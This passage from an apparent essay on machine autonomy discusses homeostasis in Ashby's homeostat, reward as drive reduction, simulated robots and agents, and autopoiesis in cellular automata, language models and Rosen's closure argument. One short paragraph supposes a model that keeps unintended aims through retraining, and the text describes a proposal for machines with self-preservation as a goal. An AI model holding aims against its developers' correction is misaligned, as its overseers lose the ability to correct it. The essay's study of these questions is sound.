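| Originating goals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Governing oneself by reasons | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total, maintenance weights** | **25** | **6** | **5** | | |
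| **Total, deliberation weights** | **9** | **4** | **17** | | |

Changing the weights moves the agent from last to first, even though all the scores stay the same. Lowering its doubtful score for goals to 0 would not change either ranking. The agent's rank therefore depends at least as much on the weights as on the agent itself.

The comparison between the bacterium and the robot is more robust. *E. coli* scores at least as high as the robot in every row, so no positive weights could put the robot ahead.

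Leaving out the seventh facet, freedom from authority, was also a choice about weights. If someone gave that facet a weight of 3 and scored *E. coli* 3 on it because nobody is entitled to overrule a bacterium, its deliberation total would rise by 9 points to 18. *E. coli* would then rank first, ahead of the agent, for a reason unrelated to deliberation.

### Why the facets occur together in organisms

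The bacterium scores high for energy, self-production and regulation because one metabolism supports all three. In some animals the connection is even closer. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes experiments in which barium made the heads of planarian flatworms rapidly disintegrate. The worms then grew new heads that worked in barium, apparently by changing the activity of only a handful of genes. They adapted to the danger by producing new parts of themselves, so the same process served both regulation and self-production.

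These facets don't always occur together. Mutant *E. coli* that can't swim still grow well in a shaken flask of broth, so self-production doesn't depend on chemotaxis. Chemotaxis depends much more on self-production, because a cell that stopped maintaining itself would soon stop swimming. Not all seven facets belong to the cluster, either. Every animal that can deliberate also maintains a living body, but most living things can't deliberate. Self-production is therefore good evidence that an organism regulates itself adaptively, but hardly any evidence that it responds to reasons.

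Engineers can give an artefact one of these abilities without the others, as with the robot and the coding agent. This seems to show that autonomy has separable facets, but only if the robot and the agent have the same properties as organisms, not just similar-looking ones.

### A set of facets, or something only organisms have

On one reading, operating without direction is the same facet of autonomy in a robot as in a bacterium, and organisms differ in having more facets, which their metabolism ties together. This reading suits many practical questions, such as whether a robot will need a person to free it from a rug, which doesn't depend on whether the robot is alive.

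On the other reading, only organisms are autonomous, and engineers have learned to copy some of the effects. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations, which someone outside the system defines, from actions, which the agent defines for itself. They use "task" as a neutral word for something a machine can do as an operation and a person can do as an action. By this standard the robot is automatic and the bacterium is autonomous, even when both are heading for a source of energy. Engineers' ability to build the effects separately would then reveal little about autonomy itself, because copying some of the effects would not make a machine partly autonomous, just as having an apple's colour does not make a wax apple partly an apple.

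A wax apple really is red, but it isn't an apple. Autonomy may be like being red, in which case an artefact can have some of it without the rest of what organisms have, or like being an apple, in which case it can't. Both views predict machines that have one facet of autonomy and lack another, so more examples of such machines won't settle which view is right.

Evidence that self-maintenance affects the other facets would be more useful. Engineers could give two machines the same controller, but make one renew its own parts and have technicians service the other, then put both in conditions that nobody had designed for. If the self-renewing machine began to detect its own failures, or pursue aims of its own, in ways that the serviced machine could not match even with equal training, that would support the view that real autonomy depends on self-maintenance. If the two machines did equally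 well, the facets would seem separable.

Software agents already provide part of this test, since they have become much more capable without maintaining themselves. A defender of the organism-only reading could predict that they will stay weak on tasks with no external check on success. Results on METR's judgment tasks fit that prediction for now, but Opus 5.5's borderline result suggests that the gap may be closing. A model that reliably kept aims its developers had not intended, across many situations and through retraining, would be stronger evidence against the organism-only reading if it had no self-maintenance to explain those aims.

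A defender of the organism-only reading could still say that such aims would not be the model's own. No behaviour could then count against that reading, and its only support would be the philosophical argument that a norm has to come from a precarious existence.

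## Applying homeostasis to machines

If norms have to come from a precarious existence, engineers could try to build machines whose own existence is precarious. Most attempts start from homeostasis, a concept that physiologists developed for animals and that researchers applied to machines early on.

The French physiologist Claude Bernard (1813–1878) recognized that the body keeps its temperature and blood sugar fairly constant while conditions outside it change. He called this constancy "the condition for the free, independent life". *Homeostasis*, an article on the history of the idea, stresses that Bernard thought animals can live independently because they are stable inside, not the reverse. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926. According to *How should we teach homeostasis?* (Kuang and Naik, 2026), he sometimes used it for the stable state and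 sometimes for the processes that maintain it. The difference matters for machines. A deep cellar stays at much the same temperature all year without any mechanism that counteracts disturbances, while a room with a thermostat has one.

Bernard and Cannon were thinking only of the fluids outside the cells of warm-blooded animals, such as blood plasma. Biologists now find homeostasis in every kingdom of life, including microbes, as *Kinorhesis* points out. Extending the concept beyond its first examples was justified in biology, so the question is how much of it applies to machines.

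### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's "essential variables" within physiological limits. When blood glucose falls below about 0.07%, for example, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. Learned behaviour can also keep these variables within limits. A kitten may walk straight into a fire, but an experienced cat controls its skin temperature by moving closer as the fire dies down and backing away when it flares up.

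Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test his account of how such behaviour could develop. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the other three. These currents moved the other magnets, and that movement changed the currents that came back. The direction and strength of each current when it arrived determined whether the magnets settled in the centre or swung away.

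A stepping switch with 25 positions controlled those directions and strengths in each unit. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers, and the four switches together offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, it closed a relay, and the unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back. The machine had no way to predict which settings would work, so it kept changing them until it reached some that did.

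In one test, Ashby reversed a connection in a single unit, so that the current drove the magnet away from the centre. The first new setting corrected this. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of doing until after he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches stepped on until they reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, those settings no longer worked.

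Ashby called such a system ultrastable and compared it with an autopilot. An autopilot keeps a plane level only if someone has connected it correctly to the ailerons, the flaps that control roll. If the connection is backwards, the autopilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat with the same fault would also make the roll worse at first, but a large enough roll would trigger new settings. This search can be slow. If one setting in ten is stable, the search takes about ten tries on average, but if only one in ten thousand is stable, the plane will probably crash first.

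Like an animal, the homeostat opposes disturbances and reorganizes when a variable goes too far. But in an organism, Ashby says, reorganization must begin before the essential variables reach the extremes compatible with life. The homeostat has no such extremes. If a magnet stuck at the end of its swing, the machine would be unstable but still a homeostat.

### Reward as a reduction in drive

The homeostat kept no record of which settings had worked. Later researchers added learning by combining homeostasis with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. A programmer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate the reward from the state of the body. For a single variable *h* with a set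 point *h*\*, the drive *D* in the simplest case is the distance between them, and the reward *r* is the reduction in drive:

*D*(*h*) = |*h*\* − *h*|

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose a robot's battery has a target of 80%. Charging it from 50% to 70% cuts the distance to the target from 30 to 10 percentage points and earns a reward of 20. If someone changes the target to 20%, the same charging increases the distance from 30 to 50 and earns a reward of −20.

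Keramati and Gutkin also allow drive to grow faster than the distance from the target, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If drive is the square of that distance and the target is 80% charge, charging from 50% to 70% gives a reward of 900 − 100 = 800, while charging from 20% to 40% gives 3,600 − 1,600 = 2,000.

Their main result is a proof that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A version with separate time steps shows why. Let *D*₀ be the drive at the start, *D*₁ the drive one step later, and so on, and let each step's delay multiply a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. The total reward is then:

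*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

Since *D*₀ is fixed, the robot can increase the total only by reducing the later drives. If γ were 1, the terms in brackets would no longer count, and only the starting and final states would matter. A robot that went from 50% to 80% charge would earn 30 whether it charged directly or first ran down to 5%. With γ at 0.9, charging directly still earns 30, but running down first earns only 22.5.

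The proof doesn't depend on what *D* measures, so it would also hold for a robot rewarded for keeping the hand of a clock near noon. The proof connects reward to stability, but whether stability helps the system survive depends on the variables and the set points.

The theory also explains how an animal can prepare for a disturbance. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with simulated agents that learned to respond to the cue because doing so reduced the temperature drop that followed. A robot could learn in the same way to charge before a long job, which is closer to Di Paolo's adaptivity than a rule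 to charge only when the battery is low.

### Whose norm is it?

Changing the target from 80% to 20% turned a success into a failure, though nothing else about the robot changed. Whoever sets the target therefore seems to decide what counts as success.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, separate two questions: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria come from the agent or from outside. The battery robot can evaluate its behaviour because it can calculate its reward itself, but the criterion comes from outside.

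*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes using the theory in future AI and autonomous robots. *Interoceptive machine framework* gives such machines a longer list of internal variables, including motor strain, heat and uncertainty. Deviations from the preferred ranges reduce the reward, and the variables also directly affect how the agent chooses actions and explores. According to the framework, these effects can't be reduced to externally defined objectives. This is true in the sense that the robot isn't simply pursuing an assigned task, but someone still has to choose the ranges, and the learning method works equally well if they are badly chosen.

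A designer might have a good reason to choose 80%, since many batteries wear out faster if they are kept full. The number would then reflect a fact about the robot's body, but the goal of making the battery last would still be the designer's.

### Inverted vision

Di Paolo's experiment with simulated robots tests robustness better than the battery does, because nobody specified how the robots should recover. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), he gave each robot a small network of artificial neurons. When a neuron's activity went out of bounds, nearby connections became easier to change. Simulated evolution selected robots that could approach a series of lights while keeping their neurons within bounds.

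Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. The robots could no longer approach the lights, and in most cases this pushed neurons out of bounds and started changes in their connections. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually adapted to radical changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Santos, Husbands and Froese later used a similar model in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* to study how instability moves a network into a new pattern of activity.

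The recovery shows that the robots could reorganize after a disruption, but it doesn't show that they needed light. Selection had favoured robots that both approached lights and kept their neurons within bounds, which is presumably why restoring one behaviour tended to restore the other. If a robot's neurons had stayed within bounds after the inversion, nothing would have triggered a change, however badly the robot steered. Di Paolo called the results preliminary and said they left a series of unsolved questions.

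### Robots controlled by Boolean networks

In Di Paolo's experiment, the designer decided what counted as normal activity for a neuron. In *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots*, Braccini, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2024) tried to let that standard emerge from the robot. Each simulated robot was a randomly wired network of 100 on-off nodes. Three nodes received signals from the environment, three acted on it, and three were "essential". The environment was another random network, with 50 nodes.

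The researchers first ran each robot without an environment and recorded how often each essential node was on. These frequencies formed the robot's "ideal profile", which for one robot was 20%, 20% and 0%. They then placed each robot in an environment and measured how far its essential nodes were from the profile. To adapt, the robot could change which of its nodes acted on the environment and which features they affected, but not what it sensed. The program kept a change if it left the robot no further from its profile than before.

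Adaptation produced no improvement in ordered networks, where disturbances tend to die out. New environments disturbed all the chaotic networks, where disturbances spread, and all of them improved. Of 500 critical networks, which lie between order and chaos, 266 improved, 173 were disturbed but didn't improve, and 61 were not disturbed.

Braccini and colleagues argue that critical networks are best suited to adaptation. The 266 disturbed critical networks that improved closed 38% of the gap on average, compared with 31% for the chaotic networks. But this comparison leaves out the 173 that failed. Counting them as zero lowers the average to about 23%, below that of the chaotic networks. The case for critical networks is stronger if one can keep only the best robots, because some critical networks closed the gap completely, while no chaotic network closed more than 66% of it.

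The ideal profile improves on the battery's target because nobody set the 20% by hand. The researchers did, however, choose a robot's activity in isolation as the state it should return to. They also ran every version of a robot from the same starting conditions and compared the results, so most of the adaptation took place between successive versions rather than within one continuous run. Braccini and colleagues call self-maintenance the "ultimate value" and say that homeostasis expresses it formally. In their simulation, though, a robot that never recovered its profile would have been no closer to breaking down.

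### Agents that regulate only their own energy

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents whose only reward came from homeostasis. In the simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to a Partner that has no other source of food. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. A run ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

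A Possessor that earned rewards only for its own energy rarely passed any food, and its runs stayed short. Letting it observe the Partner's energy made little difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

Yoshida and Man wanted to explain helping, but the failures also show that an agent can regulate a variable without keeping itself in existence. A Partner that starts with high energy and never eats lasts about 20 steps on average, and its starvation ends the run for both agents. The Possessor did the best it could for its own energy by always eating, but this cut its own run short. Its reward formula counts changes in drive and has no term for the end of a run.

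In another of their simulations, both agents move around a field, and an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. Yoshida and Man call a body vulnerable if its state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that maintaining itself gets harder as it deteriorates. This is much closer to an animal's situation, since an animal may become too weak to look for food. They also say that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because these parameters are fundamental to an agent's viability. In the simulation, however, the programmers chose the energy level at which an agent stops moving, and they could have left this limit out.

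### The case for vulnerable bodies

A physical body could supply the limits that programmers have to write into a simulation. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They propose building machines with self-preservation as an overarching goal, aided by soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid parts.

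A soft robotic hand could have sensors throughout its skin. A cut that destroyed some of them would make the hand worse at detecting sharp edges, and so more likely to be cut again. Nobody has to program this danger, because it follows from what the hand is made of. If the robot learns to protect its skin, it can use the same standard in every task, including tasks its designers never considered. If it fails too often, the hand will stop working, so the robot would have something at stake in a way that a chess program does not.

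Man and Damasio think that machines of this kind might come to care about what they do. In their view, feelings in animals express the state of life in the body and help guide behaviour. They suggest that a machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire an equivalent of feelings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes them as saying that today's robots lack feelings because their design doesn't let them represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it.

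Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, also traces organisms' goals to survival and lists homeostatic regulation as one way machines might come to resemble them. But he thinks a machine with its own goals would need a material in which processing information and maintaining the body are a single process. A conventional controller that protects a soft hand wouldn't meet that condition.

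### A regulated variable may not matter to the machine

Many machines regulate variables that have little to do with their own existence. Ashby described a car as homeostatic for the people inside it because the roof keeps their skin dry and the brakes prevent collisions that would break their bones. A car can thus keep a driver's essential variables within limits without having any of its own. The systems below differ in what happens when regulation fails.

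| System | Regulated variable | What happens outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Human body | Blood glucose | Tissues lose their main source of energy, and the person may die |
| Thermostat | Room temperature | The room gets cold, and the thermostat is unharmed |
| Homeostat | Positions of the magnets | The switches step to new settings |
| Cleaning robot | Battery charge | The robot stops until someone charges it |
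| Di Paolo's robots | Activity of neurons | Connections between neurons change |
| Boolean network robots | Activity of three nodes | The robot gets a worse score |
| Yoshida and Man's mobile agents | Energy | The agent stops moving, and a further fall ends the run |

Only the first and last rows involve anything like a viability limit, and in the last row that limit is a rule of the simulation. Man and Damasio's proposal is meant to avoid this problem, because damage can actually destroy a soft hand.

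Some ordinary machines already regulate variables on which their existence depends. When a laptop's processor heats up, the laptop speeds up its fan, slows the processor and, if necessary, shuts down. The temperature limit comes from the chip's physical properties, and without this protection the heat could ruin the chip. Few people would conclude that the laptop cares about its temperature. A machine can therefore regulate a variable its existence depends on without caring about anything.

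Man and Damasio could answer that a laptop has a few fixed responses, whereas feelings guide an animal's behaviour as a whole. Hunger, for example, changes how an animal sees, remembers and chooses. This answer is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from vulnerability to how a system represents and uses its own condition. A robot could have a fragile body without using its condition to guide its behaviour as a whole.

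### Evolution also sets targets from outside

Defenders of machine homeostasis can point out that no person chose a body temperature of about 37 °C. Ashby attributed inborn mechanisms such as shivering to natural selection, which acted on a person's ancestors. If a robot's target is not its own because it came from outside the robot, then a person's target temperature should not count as her own either.

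This reply is right about origins. The fact that evolution isn't a person doesn't make its targets intrinsic, because a target set by a blind process still comes from outside the individual. Similarly, Di Paolo's robots didn't acquire needs merely because simulated evolution had designed them.

The ability to change targets doesn't do much to distinguish organisms from machines either. Kuang and Naik describe how the body may settle around a new set point when a disturbance is too large or lasts too long for the old one. An engineer could also write a program that lowers a robot's charging target as its battery ages. In both cases, the capacity for change comes from outside the system.

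A person's body and a cleaning robot differ in what a wrong target does to them. If a person's body began to regulate its temperature at 45 °C, she would soon die, however well the mechanism worked. The target would be wrong because it would kill her, whether evolution, a surgeon or an accident had produced it. A robot with a charging target of 20% would run out of power more often, but an empty battery doesn't destroy it, so the error would mainly affect whoever wanted the floor cleaned.

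So the reply answers the objection that somebody else chose the number, but not the objection that the number may have no bearing on the system's existence. It also makes it harder to equate an organism's targets with its own good, because selection can favour responses that kill the individual, such as the self-destruction of some infected *E. coli*.

### What carries over

The concept of regulation applies easily to machines because the same test works for any system. Ashby considered a variable regulated if it varies less than it would if nothing opposed the disturbance. An engineer can therefore apply the same disturbance with the mechanism on and off, and compare how much the variable changes. Both a thermostat and a sweating animal clearly pass this test.

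Robustness also carries over to machines, but only for certain disturbances. The glass fibre and inverted vision experiments showed that a machine can recover from a change nobody prepared it for. But the change must upset the variable that triggers reorganization, and one of the machine's available settings must correct the problem. The 173 Boolean networks that were disturbed and never improved show how often the second condition can fail.

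Showing that a system needs to regulate a variable requires evidence that the system ceases to exist, or can no longer maintain itself, when the variable stays outside its limits. By this test, an animal needs glucose and a soft robot might need an intact skin, but a cleaning robot needs electricity only to clean.

Feeling requires yet another kind of evidence, since even living things regulate a great deal without it. A person in dreamless sleep breathes faster if carbon dioxide builds up in her blood. Bacteria have homeostasis, but Man and Damasio attribute feelings only to organisms "capable of mental states". On their account, an animal that feels must have something besides homeostasis that a bacterium lacks. A machine would need it too, and showing that a robot avoids damage won't settle whether the robot has it.

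Interests can even conflict with regulation. A hunger striker refuses food and lets her blood glucose fall because she cares more about something else, such as the release of a friend. Meanwhile, her body draws on its reserves to keep the level up. The variables her body regulates are evidence of what it needs to stay alive, but not of what she is willing to risk her life for.

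## Applying autopoiesis to robots and software

A machine can have homeostasis even if people built it and maintain it. Autopoiesis requires more, because an autopoietic system has to make its own parts. Even so, the concept's inventors explored it on a computer almost from the start. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) simulated what they considered a minimal autopoietic system.

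### The 1974 model

The simulation takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is empty or holds a particle. The particles are substrate (the raw material), catalysts and links. Three reactions can occur:

1. Two substrate particles next to a catalyst turn into a link, and the catalyst stays as it was.
2. Links that meet can bond. Each can have up to two bonds, so they form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
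3. A link can decay into two substrate particles, whether or not it has bonded.

Free particles move at random. Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links can't.

In the run that Varela and colleagues published, a ring formed around the catalyst within a few steps. Substrate kept drifting in, the catalyst turned it into links, and the links couldn't get out. About forty steps later a link decayed and left a gap in the ring, which a free link soon closed. The program had no rule for repairing the ring. Bianchini (2023), in *Autopoiesis of the artificial*, stresses that the organization emerged from the properties of the particles and wasn't there at the start.

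The three reactions were not quite enough for the ring to repair itself. When Barry McMullin and Varela reimplemented the model in the 1990s, they found that the free links inside the ring tended to bond with one another and get stuck, leaving none to fill a gap. The original program had another rule, omitted from the 1974 paper, that stopped free links from bonding while next to an intact stretch of chain. With that rule restored, the ring repaired itself again, so the repair depended on a detail that the definition of autopoiesis doesn't mention.

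The catalyst is a more serious problem because, as Rubin and colleagues point out, it came from outside the system. It never decays, and nothing in the model makes it. Varela and colleagues wrote that treating any component as essential is a "semantic artifice". That is true of each link but not of the catalyst, because without it the ring would lose links until it fell apart.

The model also seems to fail Montévil and Mossio's test of closure, because the ring depends on the catalyst but the catalyst doesn't depend on the ring. The ring helps maintain itself by keeping free links near any gap, which makes the model roughly comparable to a candle flame. A programmer could fix this by making catalysts decay and adding a reaction that produces new ones.

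### Gliders and blocks

Randall Beer found a simulated case of autopoiesis without a permanent catalyst. In *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015), he analysed gliders and other compact patterns as networks of processes that construct themselves and maintain their own boundaries. The components are "on" and "off" squares, and the processes are applications of the game's rule. In an earlier paper, he sorted the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those it survives.

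A simpler pattern shows how such a network can repair itself. In the Game of Life, an "on" square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" square turns on if exactly three are. In a two-by-two block, each square has three "on" neighbours, so all four stay on. If someone turns one off, the other three still have two "on" neighbours each and stay on. The missing square has exactly three, so it turns back on at the next step. No square outside the block ever has more than two, so the pattern doesn't spread.

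If this is autopoiesis, it is very easy to achieve. The objection that the game's rule does all the producing and never wears out isn't decisive, because a cell doesn't make the laws of chemistry either. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, accept patterns like these as minimal autonomous systems, with a basic kind of intelligence that comes before life. The block seems to produce and repair itself on the grid, but it's less clear what that implies about the computer.

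### Three claims about a program

Someone who calls a program autopoietic might only mean that it models autopoiesis. The 1974 program is a model in this sense. It represents some features of a cell and leaves out others, such as the production of catalysts. One judges such a model by comparing it with cells.

A bolder claim is that a pattern in the program is itself autopoietic, though only in a simulated space. Whether the definition allows this depends on the version. The 1974 wording, which Bianchini quotes, requires a unity "in the space in which the components exist", and that space could be a grid. An earlier Spanish version, as Soto-Astorga and Letelier translate it in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, requires a unity in physical space, which would exclude such a pattern.

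The 1974 program does not maintain its own physical existence, as the boldest claim would require. A computer's main memory typically stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory's circuits rewrite every bit many times a second. This is physical upkeep, but the circuits do it whether the simulated ring is intact, broken or gone. The simulated links can move to fill gaps in the ring, but they can't respond to a power failure.

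A robot's software can come slightly closer to autopoiesis by steering the robot to its charger, which helps keep the software's own memory powered. But the software still doesn't make the memory, the battery or the wheels.

### Do language models come close?

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares language models with five families of definitions of life. Hintze writes that they "come close" to meeting the autopoietic definition. They already write code and training data used to train and run language models, which he calls a first step towards producing their own components. A model also has a boundary of sorts, since it is a file on a computer, though Hintze grants that it doesn't build this boundary itself.

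A model that writes training data only weakly resembles an autopoietic system. The data usually helps train a later model and leaves the first model's own network unchanged. This is more like reproducing than staying alive, which is what the definition of autopoiesis concerns. A file's boundary also doesn't work like a cell membrane, because it is only a set of directory entries and doesn't help the model compute.

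One could strengthen Hintze's case by imagining an agent that retrains its own network and rewrites the program that runs it. The network would guide the rewriting and the program would guide the retraining, so each would depend on the other. If the hardware counted as part of the surroundings, as the gut wall does for *E. coli*, the pair might pass a formal test of closure. But neither would decay if the agent stopped working, and a factory would still have made the processor that carries out every step.

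Rubin and colleagues accept that memory, tool use, learning from a prompt and training on human feedback give language models some circularity and even some adaptive regulation. They object that these loops circulate information without regenerating the constraints that make the loops possible. The things that produce the system still come from outside it, so they call these features "engineered approximations of closure".

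They also object that people set the models' objectives, but who sets a system's goals is separate from whether it makes its own parts. An agent could choose all its own goals without making its own chips, and a cell that a bioengineer had designed to produce insulin would still make its own membrane.

In defending a Darwinian definition of life, Hintze points out that no organism builds itself entirely from scratch. Humans need amino acids they can't make, and viruses use the whole machinery of their hosts. This is a good argument against requiring complete independence. But humans assemble the amino acids they eat into their own proteins, and a language model does nothing comparable with silicon. A virus is more like a language model, but outside a cell it makes none of its parts, so it isn't autopoietic either.

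Soto-Astorga and Letelier reject language models partly on other grounds. They call the models reactive, because each state follows from past states through parameters that are fixed or adjusted by training. In their account, an organism contains a model of its surroundings that runs faster than the surroundings change. The organism acts on this model's predictions and so helps to create its *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as it exists for a particular organism. They argue that a language model's *Umwelt* comes from those of other beings.

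This contrast seems too sharp for software agents. A coding agent can predict in seconds that a change will fail tests that take an hour to run. The files it writes also become part of the environment it later works in. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that no computation can match its environment physically, because computation doesn't depend on a particular material. But a running agent is a physical process, even if its program could also run on other hardware.

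Their argument about error is stronger, but it is close to the enactivist case for intrinsic norms. Because it depends on self-production, it follows from Rubin and colleagues' objection and is not additional evidence.

In *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, Vieira and Gabora (2026) look for closure among representations instead of physical parts. They compare ideas that prompt new ideas to chemical networks whose members speed up one another's formation. They find that AI systems have limited, task-bound organization of this kind but no closure that persists from one context to another. For instance, such a network may form briefly when a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt. A lasting memory might make the closure persist, but it would still be closure among representations, so it would not show that the system makes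 its own physical parts.

### Rosen's claim and a reply in lambda calculus

So far the objections concern existing software, and better software might overcome some of them. Robert Rosen's argument is more general. He held that no computer program can model a living thing, because living things are closed to efficient causation. He described this closure with three equations:

*f*(*A*) = *B*

Φ(*B*) = *f*

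*B*(*f*) = Φ

Metabolism, *f*, turns food, *A*, into the cell's chemical network, *B*. A repair function, Φ, uses *B* to renew *f*. Something must also renew Φ. If that were another function, it would need its own maker, and so on without end. Rosen avoided this regress by having *B*, which the cell has already produced, renew Φ.

Rosen thought a program couldn't reproduce this circle because it would have to split each item into a part that acts and a part that something else acts on, and the splitting would never finish. He required a simulation to halt after a finite number of steps.

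Letelier and colleagues argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a subset of Rosen's systems. If they are, and if Rosen was right that his systems can't be modelled as computations, every computer model of autopoiesis since 1974 has modelled something else. In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), Chu and Ho concluded that Rosen's proof is wrong and that some of its central notions are ill defined. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie disputed their reading. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), Chu and Ho found neither a convincing example of a living system in a computer nor a solid argument that life can't be modelled as a computation.

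Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered Rosen by solving his equations. They used lambda calculus, a formal language in which the same expression can be a function in one place and data in another. It can express anything that a computer can compute. If *fA* means *f* applied to *A*, then *B* is *fA*, and the third equation makes Φ equal to (*fA*)*f*. Putting both into the second equation gives:

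*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

This equation has a solution, even though *f* appears on both sides, which looks like Rosen's regress. Lambda calculus has a standard operator, *Y*, such that *YG* = *G*(*YG*) for any expression *G*. If *G* is the function that turns any *x* into ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*), then *f* = *YG* solves the equation, and *B* and Φ follow from it. The solution is a finite piece of code. A working version could consist of three programs, each of which outputs the next, and Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming".

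Their solution proves only that a computable solution exists, and they don't claim that it models a cell. They find Rosen's third equation biologically implausible because cells don't make nucleic acids out of enzymes. They also think a full model of life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as the turbulent dynamics inside cells.

### Does a simulation have to halt?

In August 2026 Rubin and colleagues objected that Mossio and colleagues allow computations that never end. They argue that if every computation has to end, a model of closure runs into the halting problem, because guaranteeing that all the causal loops close in a finite time would require solving it. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

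The argument is based on a confusion between running a process and predicting whether it will end. If a rule determines each state of a simulated system from the one before, a computer can find the state at step 1,000 by applying the rule 1,000 times. It can find the state at any other step in the same way, even if the process never ends. In the Game of Life, for example, the next step is easy to work out on squared paper, but no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will die out.

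The link to the halting problem also goes in the wrong direction. Rubin and colleagues turn the question of whether a network closes into a question about whether a program halts, which shows only that the first question is no harder than the second. To prove that closure is undecidable, they would have to turn every question about halting into one about closure. Given a finite list of constraints and their dependencies, a program can check for closure by going through the possible sets of constraints.

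Mossio and colleagues anticipated the objection in an appendix. They explain that a theory of computation must include programs that may run for ever, because a theory limited to programs that always halt would have no universal machine, a machine that can run every program in the theory.

Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional. They also make a weaker claim, which is easier to accept, that an algorithm can't fully capture closure, though they don't deny that computers can simulate aspects of life. If this means that running a description of self-production isn't the same as producing oneself, they are right, but the point doesn't depend on the halting problem.

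Mossio and colleagues agree. In a Turing machine, the idealized computer on which the theory rests, only the reading head makes anything happen, and no such machine makes its own reading head. The three programs that write one another are physically data that a single processor rewrites. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands likewise distinguish systems that can be modelled computationally from systems that are computers. Their example is the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine. Equations describe it well, but it doesn't calculate anything.

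Failure to simulate a system does not show that it cannot be built. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe experiments by Garvie and colleagues, who used artificial evolution to design transistor circuits that steered robots by vision. The circuits relied on such fine physical effects that they worked significantly worse when moved to another part of the same chip, and algorithms based on a detailed analysis of them failed to reproduce their behaviour. Even if no program could model a living thing, engineers might still build one out of matter. Rosen's argument would then be an obstacle for software but not for robots or chemistry.

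### When looser use changes the subject

Bianchini gives a good reason not to reserve autopoiesis for biochemistry. According to the 1974 paper, different kinds of components can realize the same organization if they have the properties it requires. The organization depends on how the parts are related, not what they are made of. Bianchini therefore thinks autopoiesis could guide the design of artificial systems that maintain themselves.

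He doesn't think the main kinds of AI qualify. A neural network organizes itself during training, but within a layout its designers fixed, and it doesn't continuously construct itself as a living system does. He finds more promise in "chemical AI", which uses reacting chemicals to carry out logic or imitate neurons. He sees no obstacle in principle to realizing the same organization on ordinary computers.

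An ant colony is a harder case. It coordinates itself through chemical signals and resembles an autopoietic system in many respects, but it has no distinct boundary, and each ant is already a self-producing unit. Bianchini suggests a more flexible idea of unity to accommodate such cases, but warns that if the idea is too weak, the theory might lose its power to explain living things.

A system made of different materials from a cell can therefore still be autopoietic in the strict sense, but one that doesn't produce its own parts can't. To test a looser use of the term, one can ask whether it still supports the conclusions people draw from the strict one. If a cell is autopoietic, it will fall apart when its activity stops, and its boundary doesn't depend on an observer. A chatbot that updates its memory need not have either property. Gershenson's ratio already departs from the strict sense,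 because a system can score well on it without producing anything.

Other terms usually describe robots and software more exactly than "autopoietic" does, without implying that the systems make themselves. A network that adjusts its own weights is self-modifying, and a program that restarts after a crash is self-recovering. Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "language automata", which are structured by human purposes but have no purposes of their own.

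### What a strict case would take

To meet the definition in physical space, an artificial system would have to do all of the following:

- make its working parts from simpler materials, including the parts that make other parts;
- make and repair a boundary that holds those parts together as one system;
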